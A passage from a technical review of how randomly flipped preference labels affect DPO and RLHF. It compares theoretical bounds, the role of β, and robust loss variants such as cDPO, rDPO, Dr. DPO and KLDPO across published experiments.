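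Liang and colleagues' results with longer training are consistent with this. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to summarise Reddit posts and asked GPT-4 to compare its summaries with the preferred ones in the dataset. With the original labels, DPO's win rate rose from 49.0% after one epoch to 53.6% after two. With an extra 20% of the labels flipped, it fell from 42.4% after one epoch to 39.2% after three. Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 56.8% to 48.6% over the same period.

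### When similar pairs share parameters

In a real network, changing the parameters to fit one pair also changes the margins of similar pairs, so correct labels on those pairs counteract a flipped label. If the network can't distinguish the flipped pairs from the correct ones, their labels have the same effect as many labels on one pair.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a result of this kind for DPO, IPO and SLiC. They represent each prompt as a vector of d numbers and assume the prompts form two clusters, each with a different single token as the better answer. They train on N labels, each flipped with probability ε, and measure the error as the share of new pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly.

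The explanation starts with the first training step. Every margin is zero, so every pair has the same weight, β/2, and a flipped pair pulls exactly as hard as a correct one. With 20% of labels flipped, the average gradient on similar pairs points the same way as with clean labels and is 60% as strong. The boundary between the two clusters therefore starts to form in the right place. Im and Li show that it stays there for a limited time, during which the error is at most about

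exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))),

up to a constant factor. Here γ measures how tightly the vectors in each cluster point in the same direction. The two clusters must also point in sufficiently different directions, and the flip rate must satisfy

ε ≤ ½ − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) √(log N / N) ).

The error bound doesn't depend on the flip rate, but it is guaranteed only when that rate is below the threshold. More data raises the threshold towards 50%. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of labels needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate, so a flip rate of 20% requires about 2.8 times as much data as clean labels, and 40% requires 25 times as much.

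The clustering matters even more. With d = 512, the exponential is about 0.00004 when γ = ½ and 0.47 when γ = ⅛. A value as large as 0.47 gives almost no information.

β appears in neither the error bound nor the threshold. It enters only through the limit on training time, which for DPO is proportional to 1/β². Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 shortens the covered period by a factor of 25. But the margins also grow 25 times as fast at the start, because β multiplies both the gradient and the log-ratio. The theorem therefore covers about the same growth in the margins at either β. A larger β gets there sooner and with a smaller change in the policy, and is neither more nor less tolerant of flips.

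Im and Li tested the predictions by fully fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements about how an AI model might behave. One set concerned willingness to make acausal trades, and the other a desire to remove safety precautions. In the model's internal representation, the statements to endorse and those to reject were 18.3 units apart in the first set and 5.1 in the second. As they flipped more labels, accuracy held up longer on the first set and approached a straight-line decline much sooner on the second.

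Among the models tested, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B separated the statements best and tolerated flipped labels best, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B did worst on both. These preferences are easy compared with chat data, where a good and a bad answer can run to hundreds of tokens and differ in one sentence. The guarantee also covers only ranking. A model can rank every pair correctly even when flipped labels have halved its reward gaps, and its written answers would then improve less than they should.

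Work on detecting flipped labels also provides evidence that networks partly resist them. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) flipped 20% of the labels in a dataset and scored each pair by how strongly the policy's margin contradicted its label. Over the training run, a flipped pair scored higher than an unaltered one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They trained with a corrected loss that uses this score, so plain DPO might separate the pairs less well.

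Liang and colleagues prove that DPO's loss is unreliable for telling correct labels from flipped ones when people's preferences are weak. Suppose 60% of people prefer the better answer in each of two pairs, and 30% of labels flip. The best prediction from the flipped data is then 54%. To guarantee that a correct label has a lower loss than a flipped one, the model's predictions must be within four percentage points of that figure. That allows an error in the log-odds of about 1.6 at β = 0.1 but only 0.3 at β = 0.5. Both tolerances are the same fraction of the change that DPO has to make at each β, so here too β only rescales the problem.

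### How much do flips cost at one setting?

Most experiments with flipped labels vary the flip rate and keep β fixed. For example, *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) tests plain DPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as a baseline for a method that gives uncertain pairs less weight. The table shows these results alongside others for plain DPO. The rows use different measures, so figures can only be compared within a row.

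| Test | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: ranking accuracy, dialogues, Pythia-2.8B | 63.6 | 62.3 | 61.3 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| Abas and colleagues: GSM8K, 7–8B models | 58.7 | 56.2 | 47.6 | 42.1 | – |
| Liang and colleagues: win rate, chat (UltraFeedback), Mistral-7B | 90.6 | – | 86.2 | – | 82.7 |
| Liang and colleagues: win rate, summaries, Mistral-7B | 63.0 | – | 56.8 | – | 49.6 |
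| Liang and colleagues: win rate, summaries, Llama-2-7B | 56.8 | – | 42.4 | – | 35.2 |

The damage from flipped labels varies widely. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered Mistral's win rate in chat by 8 points and Llama's in summarising by 22 points. Some of this difference probably comes from the measures, since a model with a win rate near 90% can get much worse before the judge changes its verdicts. The rest is consistent with Im and Li's point that tolerance depends on the data and on how well the model already separates good answers from bad ones.

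The GSM8K result is the most worrying. Abas and colleagues label the figures as win rates, but the figure for clean labels equals the accuracy they report for DPO elsewhere in the paper. If the figures are accuracies, DPO with 20% of its labels flipped left the model less accurate than it was before preference training, when it scored 52.3%.

Smaller reward gaps alone are unlikely to cause this, because a model that moves half as far in the right direction should still improve. It seems more likely that DPO is learning the individual mistakes, as it does when the reference model is good and each pair has only one label. The GSM8K dataset had one pair for each prompt.

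### Sweeps of β on flipped data

Testing whether β can limit this damage requires varying both β and the flip rate, as Wu and colleagues did on the film reviews. They flipped 40% of the preference pairs and left the supervised stage unchanged. DPO did much worse than with the original pairs, and lowering β didn't restore its performance. They conclude that adjusting β helps against reference noise but leaves DPO vulnerable to flipped labels.

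In a related test at β = 0.1, they flipped 10% or 30% of the pairs and trained for one epoch. The KL divergence from the reference model grew more slowly than with clean labels. Smaller reward gaps would have this effect, and a lower β ought to correct it. If flips shrank every gap by the same factor, a low enough β would recover exactly the policy that clean labels produce. Lowering β failed at 40% flips, which suggests that the flips had also changed the direction in which the policy moved. Either uneven shrinkage or learning individual wrong labels would do that. Short training could have contributed too, because a lower β puts the target policy further from the reference model, so it takes longer to reach.

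Wu and colleagues also varied β on the Anthropic HH dialogues at several flip rates. They compared DPO with Dr. DPO, their loss for flipped labels, by measuring how often each ranked test pairs correctly. They report that Dr. DPO had a steady advantage at every β they tried. This shows that changing the loss helps in a way that adjusting β doesn't, but not whether DPO's best β rises or falls as flips become more common, which someone choosing β for a noisy dataset would want to know.

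*β-DPO* (2024) reports that the best β varies with how informative the preference pairs are, and it resets β for each batch during training. Because all pairs in a batch get the same β, this adjustment can't treat a flipped pair differently from a correct one. The method relies on a separate filtering step for outlying pairs.

Sweeps without added flips show how poorly a good β carries over from one setting to another.

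| Sweep | Loss | Labels flipped by the researchers | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutulescu and colleagues, 11 ability benchmarks | DPO | None | About 0.02 |
| Wu and colleagues, dialogues | DPO | None | 0.15 |
| Abas and colleagues | TUR-DPO | None | About 2 |
| Wu and colleagues, film reviews | DPO | 40% | No lower value restored clean performance |

The best values of β differ by a factor of 100, but they come from studies that measured different things. Dutulescu and colleagues measured ability, at a high learning rate. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge dialogues, and raising β from 0.1 to 0.15 improved the result only from 54.4% to 55.4%. TUR-DPO adds a second reward to the margin, so its β also sets the weight of the log-ratios against that reward. Abas and colleagues also give the KL penalty a coefficient of 1/β in their theory, the inverse of DPO's convention, although β multiplies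 the log-ratios in their loss as usual.

The film-review sweep doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues' finding that a smaller β helps against reference noise, because the sweep made the labels worse but left the reference model good. With worse labels, a smaller β makes up for shrunken reward gaps, but it also ties the policy less closely to a reference model that was more reliable than many of the labels.

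Raising β is the less explored option. It should help most when the reference model is strong, each pair has only one label, and training is long enough to fit the wrong labels. A fair test would both raise and lower β at each rate of flipped labels, and save checkpoints throughout training. Otherwise, a larger β could appear to limit the damage from flipped labels when stopping training earlier with a smaller β would have worked just as well.

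## Do wrong labels hurt DPO more than RLHF?

Wrong labels are commonly thought to hurt DPO more than RLHF. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this to DPO's lack of a reward model, which would smooth out errors in the labels. It calls this weakness the main barrier to DPO replacing PPO on large, noisy datasets. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (2024) cites evidence that reward modelling tolerates up to 30% wrong labels. But any smoothing can't come from the reward model's loss, because DPO uses the same loss.

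### The same loss gives the same bias

In the earlier example with 20% of labels flipped, DPO fitted a reward gap of 1.05 instead of 2.20. With plentiful labels, an explicit reward model fits the same gap, so RLHF's policy falls short by the same amount as DPO's at any given β.

Under the conditions of Swamy and colleagues' theorem, the match between DPO and RLHF holds for any set of comparisons, including a small one or one with wrong labels.

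In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) use this similarity to apply the same correction to both DPO and reward-model training. The correction assumes that labels are flipped at random at a known rate ε. Even with the correction, flips multiply the main term in their bound on DPO's parameter error by 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.7 at a flip rate of 20% and 5 at 40%.

### What a separate reward model makes possible

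If RLHF does resist wrong labels better, the reason probably lies in how people train and use the reward model.

Early stopping may protect RLHF from wrong labels more than it protects DPO. Azar and colleagues credit it with keeping RLHF's policy near the reference model. If reward-model training stops while the gap between the two responses' rewards is finite, a larger β also reduces the harm from a wrong label. DPO can stop early too, but the same stopping point has to suit both the reward and the policy.

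Researchers can also change β after seeing how the policy behaves. With RLHF, they can keep the same reward model and rerun only the reinforcement learning, whereas with DPO they normally have to train on the preference pairs again.

Averaging several reward models trained on different subsets of the data can cancel errors that differ between them, such as those from memorising wrong labels. It can't undo the shrinkage from 2.20 to 1.05, because every model has it. Testing a reward model on carefully checked pairs can reveal a serious fault before any policy is trained on that model. The same test works on DPO's implicit reward, but only after the policy has learned from the bad labels.

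A policy can also be adjusted after DPO. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, estimate how far off each answer's reward could be, given how well the comparisons connect it to other answers. They subtract that amount, κ, from the reward, which multiplies the answer's probability by exp(−κ/β) before rescaling. At β = 0.1, a κ of 0.5 cuts the probability to 0.7% of what it was. In a small grid world, the adjusted policy earned 6.9% more than DPO's. A related reweighting of a language model with 0.5 billion parameters left its ranking accuracy unchanged at 58%. The method penalises answers with few comparisons, but it cannot detect wrong labels.

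### A theory that covers both methods

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) analyses RLHF and DPO under the same label corruption. An adversary may inspect the dataset and change up to a share α of the labels, which is harsher than random flipping. The analysis assumes that the true reward is linear in known features for RLHF, and that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in known features, up to a constant, for DPO.

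Both methods then reduce to the same logistic regression. Its input is the difference between the two answers' features, and it estimates the reward's parameters in RLHF and β times the change in the policy's parameters in DPO. For both, the bound on lost reward contains a term proportional to √α, where α is the share of corrupted labels. More data can't remove this term, but cutting α from 20% to 5% halves it.

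The important difference is that RLHF's bound depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy, while DPO's depends on how well they cover the worst-covered policy in its class. If the measure of poor coverage is 4 for RLHF and 100 for DPO, DPO's bound is about five times as large, because each bound contains the square root of that measure.

This advantage depends on pessimism as well as a reward model. The RLHF algorithm in the theorem considers every reward consistent with the data, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case gain over a reference policy. Ordinary PPO training doesn't do this, and without it the guarantee for RLHF requires data that cover every direction in the feature space. The shared √α also doesn't prove that wrong labels hurt both methods equally, because these are only upper bounds and the best known lower bound is proportional to α.

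For a fixed range of rewards, DPO's bound shrinks in proportion to 1/β. But the bound is on the shortfall from the best KL-penalised policy at that β, and a larger β keeps that policy closer to the reference model. Increasing β therefore reduces both the error and the intended improvement, as it does with random flips.

Zhou and colleagues also consider labellers who protect their privacy by flipping their own labels at a known rate. Correcting for a 27% flip rate scales up the signal from each label by a factor of about 2.2. The correction also magnifies an adversary's changes to the labels if the adversary makes them after the privacy step, but not if they come before it. This holds for both RLHF and DPO. The experiments used GPT-2-large and 1,697 pairs of answers about financial choices, but they trained only DPO and a corrected version of it, so they don't compare DPO with RLHF.

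### Does the damage grow more slowly in RLHF?

Guo (2026) claims a much bigger difference in a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*. Let γ measure how far people's choices depart from the Bradley–Terry model. By Guo's theorem, DPO's loss of reward is at least proportional to γ, while RLHF's is at most proportional to γ², so RLHF would lose almost no reward when γ is small.

The argument for DPO models the departure by replacing a share γ of the choices with coin tosses, which amounts to flipping half that share of the labels. At γ = 0.2, a 90% preference becomes 82%, and DPO fits a gap of 1.52 instead of 2.20. This calculation is correct, but a reward model fitted to the same choices would also fit a gap of 1.52.

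RLHF avoids the harm from wrong labels only if we assume that its reward model can express a reward within about γ² of the true one. Even then, training doesn't necessarily find that reward. The logistic loss is lowest for a reward that reproduces the recorded 82%, and a more flexible reward model will match this figure more closely. Training would need further information, such as the flip rate or some clean labels, to recover the original 90%. The assumption also doesn't distinguish RLHF from DPO, because DPO's implicit rewards include the true one whenever the policy model can express the ideal policy.

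How fast the damage grows also depends on how you measure it. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, β = 1, and the ideal policy gives the better answer 90% of the time. With plentiful labels, RLHF and DPO both produce the policies in this table.

| γ | How often the policy gives the better answer | Loss in expected reward | Loss in the RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86% | 0.088 | 0.008 |
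| 0.2 | 82% | 0.176 | 0.029 |

In both DPO and RLHF, doubling γ doubles the loss in expected reward and nearly quadruples the loss in the RLHF objective, which includes the KL penalty.

Guo also ran a simulation with 500 items, and its results do favour RLHF. The table gives expected rewards for the narrowest and widest networks, averaged over 50 trials.

| γ | DPO, width 256 | RLHF, width 256 | DPO, width 4,096 | RLHF, width 4,096 |
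|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.941 | 0.938 | 0.944 | 0.942 |
| 0.1 | 0.817 | 0.831 | 0.824 | 0.886 |
| 0.2 | 0.728 | 0.749 | 0.734 | 0.841 |

With the widest networks, RLHF lost 0.056 at γ = 0.1 and 0.101 at γ = 0.2, whereas quadratic growth would have made the second loss 0.224. RLHF's loss grew slightly less than in proportion to γ, as did DPO's, which rose from 0.120 to 0.210. RLHF lost only about half as much as DPO, which would matter in practice. The theorem doesn't explain this difference, but some form of regularisation in the reward model might.

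Guo recommends RLHF for real preference data partly because estimates from annotator disagreement put γ between 0.06 and 0.14. But people can disagree often and still follow the Bradley–Terry model, so disagreement alone doesn't measure γ.

### Training the policy to match a reward model

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, tested what an explicit reward model adds without fresh samples. They first fit a reward model to the preference pairs, then train the policy on the same pairs with the loss

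[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − m]²,

where m is DPO's margin for y₁ over y₂. If the reward gap is 2, the loss is lowest when the log-odds have changed by 2/β, so β does the same job as in RLHF. Fisch and colleagues prove that exact optimisation on data covering every possible answer gives the RLHF optimum for that reward.

For the main experiment, they trained a reward model on comparisons of Reddit summaries, treated its scores as the truth and relabelled every pair to match. The longer summary won in 61% of the relabelled pairs. They then selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each, in which the longer summary won in 20% to 80% of pairs. All policies and new reward models started from PaLM-2-XS, a small Google model, and each DPO variant could use any of seven values of β from 0.01 to 100.

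Distillation produced significantly better policies than DPO and IPO when the longer summary won in at most half of the pairs. Distillation from a single reward model also beat both when the longer summary won in more than 60% of pairs. The reward models trained for about six passes over their 30,000 pairs and the policies for about five over theirs, so fewer passes can't explain distillation's advantage.

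On data that favoured short summaries, the best method generally used five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias. The policy could match whichever reward model was closest, subject to a penalty for moving away from the reference model. It often ended up closest to a reward model whose bias was the opposite of the data's. Building such an ensemble requires knowing in advance that length is the problem. Using checkpoints from one reward model's training run instead gave no gain.

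All the labels in this experiment were correct by the standard the researchers used for scoring, but the selection of pairs was misleading. The results are therefore evidence about reward errors rather than flipped labels. The best β for the DPO variants fell as the share of wins for longer summaries rose, so it was higher when the data pointed away from the true reward, as one would expect if β protects against reward errors.

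On an ordinary dialogue dataset, the benefit almost disappeared. Distillation from one reward model tied with DPO, with each winning 48.2% of their direct comparisons. The ensemble version beat DPO by 49.7% to 46.9%.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* cites this method as the closest to its own, but objects that it is unclear how to choose the set of reward models. The paper's own method, which protects against changes in the mix of prompts, improved both RLHF and DPO on unfamiliar tasks, especially reasoning.

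### Flipping labels in both pipelines

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) flipped labels for both reward models and DPO in *Two Minds Better Than One*. The table shows how often their 3-billion-parameter reward models ranked test pairs correctly.

| Training data | Test data | 0% flipped | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | HH-RLHF | 68.1 | 66.5 | 60.0 |
| HH-RLHF | RewardBench | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
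| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 72.6 | 67.3 | 62.6 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 71.8 | 70.2 | 66.5 |
| Skywork-Reward | RewardBench | 83.9 | 69.4 | 60.6 |

Flipping 20% of the labels lowered the score of the model trained on Skywork-Reward, a carefully curated dataset, by more than 14 points, but lowered the HH-RLHF model's score by less than 2. The claim that reward models tolerate 30% wrong labels therefore can't hold for every dataset. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% to 30% of the HH-RLHF labels were already noisy, which may be why further flips had so little effect.

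DPO's drop in performance on HH-RLHF was similarly small. With 20% of the labels flipped, its win rate, counting ties as half, fell from 86.0% to 83.5% for helpfulness and from 71.0% to 69.5% for harmlessness. A point of win rate isn't the same as a point of ranking accuracy, so we can't tell from these figures which method was hurt more. The researchers also trained policies with PPO, but compared them only with other PPO policies.

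Other experiments measure how much wrong labels hurt DPO, again without an RLHF policy for comparison. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), flipping 40% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate from 84.5% to 79.6% on Anthropic's HH dialogues and from 60.3% to 55.5% on a second dataset, averaged over ten runs. These drops are far milder than the "catastrophic overfitting" that *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* warns of, though DPO did much worse in the mathematics test described earlier. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made some pairs more likely to flip than others and found DPO and SimPO the most sensitive of the methods it tested. The more resistant methods were variants of DPO, so improving on DPO's tolerance doesn't require a separate reward model.

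Filtering out suspect pairs also helps both pipelines. Zhang and colleagues train two reward models. In each batch, each model selects the 70% or 80% of pairs on which its loss is lowest, and the other model trains on them. With 40% of labels flipped, this raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 68.2%. Letting one model pick its own pairs worked less well, because it tends to keep labels that agree with its mistakes. The same exchange between two DPO policies gave an average win rate of 76.3% across three flip rates, compared with 71.6% for the best of the other DPO variants. Filtering takes more compute in DPO because it requires training two full policies, whereas RLHF can use two smaller reward models and train one policy.

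## Which changes to the DPO loss make it tolerate wrong labels?

Instead of filtering out suspect pairs, researchers can keep every pair and change the loss. The proposed changes differ in how they treat a pair whose label the policy contradicts. Some give the pair less weight, others give it more, and one can train on the reversed label.

One pair from earlier is enough to compare most of these changes. 90% of people prefer answer A and 20% of labels flip, so 74% of the recorded labels favour A. DPO therefore fits a reward gap of 1.05 instead of the true 2.20. In the formulas below, m is DPO's margin for the recorded winner over the recorded loser.

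### Label smoothing

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which *Provably Robust DPO* credits to Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, treats every label as correct with probability 1 − ε. Its loss on a pair is

−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m).

With a single label, DPO's loss keeps falling as m grows, whereas cDPO's is lowest at m = log[(1 − ε)/ε]. For ε = 0.1, that minimum is at m = 2.2, which means the log-odds change by 22 at β = 0.1 and by 4.4 at β = 0.5. So β limits how far the policy moves, as it does in IPO, and one wrong label can't drive an answer's probability to zero.

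When a pair has many labels, smoothing makes the bias worse. At ε = 0.2, cDPO fits the example pair as if 64% of labels favoured A (0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26). The flips had already cut the reward gap to 1.05, and smoothing cuts it further to 0.59.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Robust DPO (rDPO), the method that *Provably Robust DPO* proposes, subtracts part of the loss that the opposite label would have produced:

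[−(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose the policy's margin in favour of the better answer is 1, so DPO's loss on a correct label is 0.31. At ε = 0.2, rDPO's loss is −0.02 if the label is correct and 1.65 if it has flipped. Its average loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65, which is also 0.31. This average equals DPO's loss on a correct label at every margin, so with enough labels, rDPO on flipped data has the same optimum as DPO on clean data. In the example, rDPO converts the recorded 74% into (0.74 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4), or 90%, and fits the full gap of 2.20.

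The user has to supply ε, and setting it too low has a different effect from setting it too high. If the user assumes 10% of labels are flipped, the 74% becomes 80%, which leaves the margin too small. If the user assumes 30%, it becomes 110%, which no policy can match, so the loss has no minimum and the margin grows without limit. The paper suggests tuning ε by cross-validation.

A biased loss can also recover the gap. Allowing for flips, the negative log-likelihood of the recorded label is −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)]. *Provably Robust DPO* does not use this loss because its average over flips differs from the clean DPO loss. But with plentiful labels, its minimum still gives the correct gap, since the predicted share of labels for A reaches 74% only when σ(m) is 0.9. It also never exceeds −log ε, or 1.6 here, while the DPO and rDPO losses grow without limit as the policy contradicts a label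 more strongly.

DPO, cDPO and rDPO all multiply the same gradient direction by β and by a weight. The weight is σ(−m) in DPO, σ(−m) − ε in cDPO, and σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε) in rDPO. The table gives the weights at ε = 0.2.

| Margin | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 |

rDPO pulls harder than DPO on every pair, flipped ones included, and never stops pulling. This works if correct labels outnumber flipped ones on the same pair or on similar pairs that share parameters. On an isolated pair with a single wrong label, rDPO does more damage than DPO.

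### Does rDPO's theory favour a particular β?

For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d known features, up to a constant, the error bound on rDPO's parameters with n pairs is proportional to

1/(γβ(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n),

where γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the margins that the policy class allows. That slope shrinks exponentially as β grows, so the bound is large when β is very small and also when β is large. *Provably Robust DPO* concludes that β needs tuning.

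But β and the flip rate are separate factors in the bound. More flips raise the bound by the same proportion at every β, so the β that minimises it is the same with 40% of labels flipped as with none. The theorem therefore gives no reason to change β when labels are noisy. The bound is also on the distance to the best policy for the chosen β, and that policy changes with β.

The paper's main experiment suits the method well. GPT-2-large completed film reviews from their first 20 tokens, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, so that every pair had a clear right answer, and then flipped 40% of the labels at random. They also trained reward models on the flipped data and ran PPO. The table shows the average reward at the end of training.

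| Method | Clean labels | 40% flipped | 40% flipped, smoothed loss | 40% flipped, rDPO's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The correction restored DPO completely. Smoothing made DPO worse, as expected from the extra shrinkage. If everyone agrees and 40% of labels are flipped, DPO fits a gap of 0.41, while cDPO with ε = 0.4 fits a gap of 0.08. But smoothing helped the reward model, which shrinkage doesn't explain.

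This is also one of the few direct tests of whether wrong labels hurt DPO more than RLHF, and here they hurt RLHF more. The test covers one easy task and a small model, so it is better evidence that wrong labels don't always hurt DPO more than that they generally hurt RLHF more.

The gains were smaller on Anthropic's HH dialogues with ε set to 0.1. DPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate over the supervised model by 45.8%, cDPO by 39.2% and rDPO by 51.2%.

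### Giving less weight to pairs that the policy contradicts

Wu and colleagues designed Dr. DPO to work without an estimate of the flip rate. Let h = log σ(m) be the log-likelihood of a recorded label. DPO minimises the average of −h, while Dr. DPO minimises

−β′ log( average of exp(h/β′) ).

The new coefficient, β′, has a different role from β. The gradient now gives each pair an additional weight proportional to exp(h/β′), so β′ controls how much these weights differ between pairs.

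Their example has two pairs. The policy gives the first label a probability of 90% (a log-likelihood h of −0.1) and the second, which has flipped, 37% (h = −1.0). Each pair's weight is proportional to exp(h/β′). At β′ = 0.1, this is e^(−1), or 0.37, for the first pair and e^(−10), or 0.00005, for the second, so the pair that the policy already fits well gets 99.99% of the weight. At β′ = 1, which Wu and colleagues recommend as a default, the split is 71% to 29%. As β′ grows, the weights become equal and Dr. DPO becomes DPO.

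At the default setting, exp(h) is the probability that the model gives to a recorded label, so Dr. DPO maximises the average of those probabilities. If that average is s before a fraction ε of the labels are flipped at random, its expected value afterwards is ε + (1 − 2ε)s. That value increases with s whenever ε is below 50%, so the same policy maximises both, and Dr. DPO can be used without knowing ε. This robustness to flips is a better argument for the method than its connection with DRO.

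The drawback of Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 is that it fits a majority preference as if it were unanimous. If 74% of a pair's labels favour A, the average probability is highest when the policy's predicted preference for A is 100%. The best margin is therefore infinite at every β, as it is for DPO when a pair's labels all agree. When β′ is above 1 and labels are plentiful, the best margin is finite, at β′/(β′ − 1) times DPO's. For β′ = 2 it is twice DPO's, or 2.09 in the example, close to the true gap of 2.20. But if no labels had been flipped and people really were split 74 to 26, the true gap would be 1.05, and Dr. DPO would still fit 2.09.

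### Two opposite weightings called robust

KLDPO, one of the methods Xu and colleagues propose, instead gives more weight to pairs with higher loss. Its weights are proportional to exp(loss/τ), where τ is a temperature the user chooses. On the same two pairs at τ = 0.1, the badly fitted pair gets 99.99% of the weight.

The next table shows how strongly one pair influences the policy, relative to a pair with zero margin, when β′ and τ are both 1.

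| Margin | DPO | Dr. DPO | KLDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.96 | 0.07 | 54.6 |
| −2 | 1.76 | 0.42 | 7.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

KLDPO and Dr. DPO are both called "distributionally robust" because they search the distributions within a KL radius of the data. KLDPO picks the one with the highest loss, as distributionally robust optimization (DRO) requires, whereas Dr. DPO picks the one with the highest log-likelihood and therefore the lowest loss. This is the best case for the model, although Wu and colleagues call it the worst case. In their example, reweighting raises the sum of the log-likelihoods from −1.1 to −0.2. Replacing τ with −β′ in KLDPO's loss gives Dr. DPO's, so the two losses differ only in the sign of that parameter.

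The sign also undermines a guarantee in the Dr. DPO paper. Wu and colleagues state that, with enough data, their loss is an upper bound on the loss under any distribution within the radius. The data's own distribution is always within the radius, but in the two-pair example its average loss is 0.55, above the Dr. DPO loss of 0.17. Adding more copies of the two pairs wouldn't change either figure.

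Favouring the best case still makes sense when labels flip at random, because the pairs that a partly trained policy contradicts are more likely to be mislabelled. KLDPO suits a change of population, as in the earlier example where 80% of recorded choices favour one answer but future users agree less. In that case, the labels that the policy contradicts record real preferences. With plentiful labels, KLDPO multiplies DPO's margin by τ/(τ + 1). At τ = 1 it predicts a 67% preference for that answer instead of 80%, while Dr. DPO at β′ = 2 predicts 94%.

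Under these ideal conditions, changing β alone can give the same result as either method. KLDPO at τ = 1 gives the same policy as DPO with β doubled, and Dr. DPO at β′ = 2 gives the same policy as DPO with β halved, though no positive β matches Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 or below. The earlier DRO example had no equivalent β because it fixed the radius, rather than the temperature, for each pair. The weights can also have effects that β can't reproduce when pairs share parameters and have one label each, because reducing one pair's weight then lets the other pairs determine its margin.

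In one experiment on shifts in preference, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then moved the evaluation towards anger. DPO did best when the evaluation was close to the training preferences and got worse as it moved away, while KLDPO stayed stable. In another, a reward model picked the best and worst of ten answers to each prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B and τ = 0.005, KLDPO scored 72% on a test of following instructions, compared with 62% for DPO, and 24% on mathematics, compared with 3%. KLDPO did worse on multistep reasoning, scoring 34% to DPO's 44%.

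At τ = 0.005, a difference of 0.01 in loss multiplies a pair's weight by 7.4, so a few badly fitted pairs dominate. This is tolerable when one reward model labels everything consistently and those pairs are probably labelled correctly. If 20% of labels were flipped at random, many of them would be mislabelled. The main experiments included no flipped labels.

WDPO, Xu and colleagues' version with a Wasserstein adversary, adds a penalty to the DPO loss for how sharply the loss changes when the input changes slightly. The penalty requires an extra gradient calculation, so to limit compute they ran only KLDPO on the 8B model.

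### How much does Dr. DPO help?

Wu and colleagues compared these losses on the HH dialogues with Pythia-2.8B. As in their other tests, they measured ranking accuracy on test pairs and win rates as judged by GPT-4.

| Loss | Accuracy, 0% flipped | Accuracy, 20% | Accuracy, 40% | Win rate, 0% | Win rate, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 61.3 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| cDPO | 63.5 | 61.5 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
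| rDPO | 64.4 | 62.5 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO had the best accuracy at every flip rate, but it was only slightly less sensitive to added flips than DPO. Raising the flip rate from 0% to 40% lowered its accuracy by 7.4 points and DPO's by 8.4. Dr. DPO already had most of its 40% lead with the original labels. Wu and colleagues take this early lead as a sign that the original dataset contains wrong labels, which is plausible for HH. It could also mean that Dr. DPO's larger margins suit this dataset for some other reason.

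Dr. DPO's win rate was 5 points higher with 40% of the labels flipped than with none flipped, and rDPO's also rose slightly. This is strange because random flips remove information about what people prefer. Dr. DPO's ranking accuracy did fall, as expected. The increases in win rate may be due to chance, or GPT-4 may reward something the labels don't measure. The flips may also have slowed training and prevented some over-optimisation. Whatever the cause, a metric that can rise by 5 points when the data get much worse can't measure robustness precisely, so Dr. DPO's 12.7-point lead over DPO at 40% flips probably overstates its advantage.

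With 40% of labels flipped, Dr. DPO's final KL divergence from its reference model was 7.96 nats, compared with 8.32 for DPO, so a larger divergence doesn't explain Dr. DPO's lead. Dr. DPO doesn't need the flip rate as an input, but knowing it would still help in choosing β′, because the best β′ fell as the flip rate rose.

### Hedging only the label

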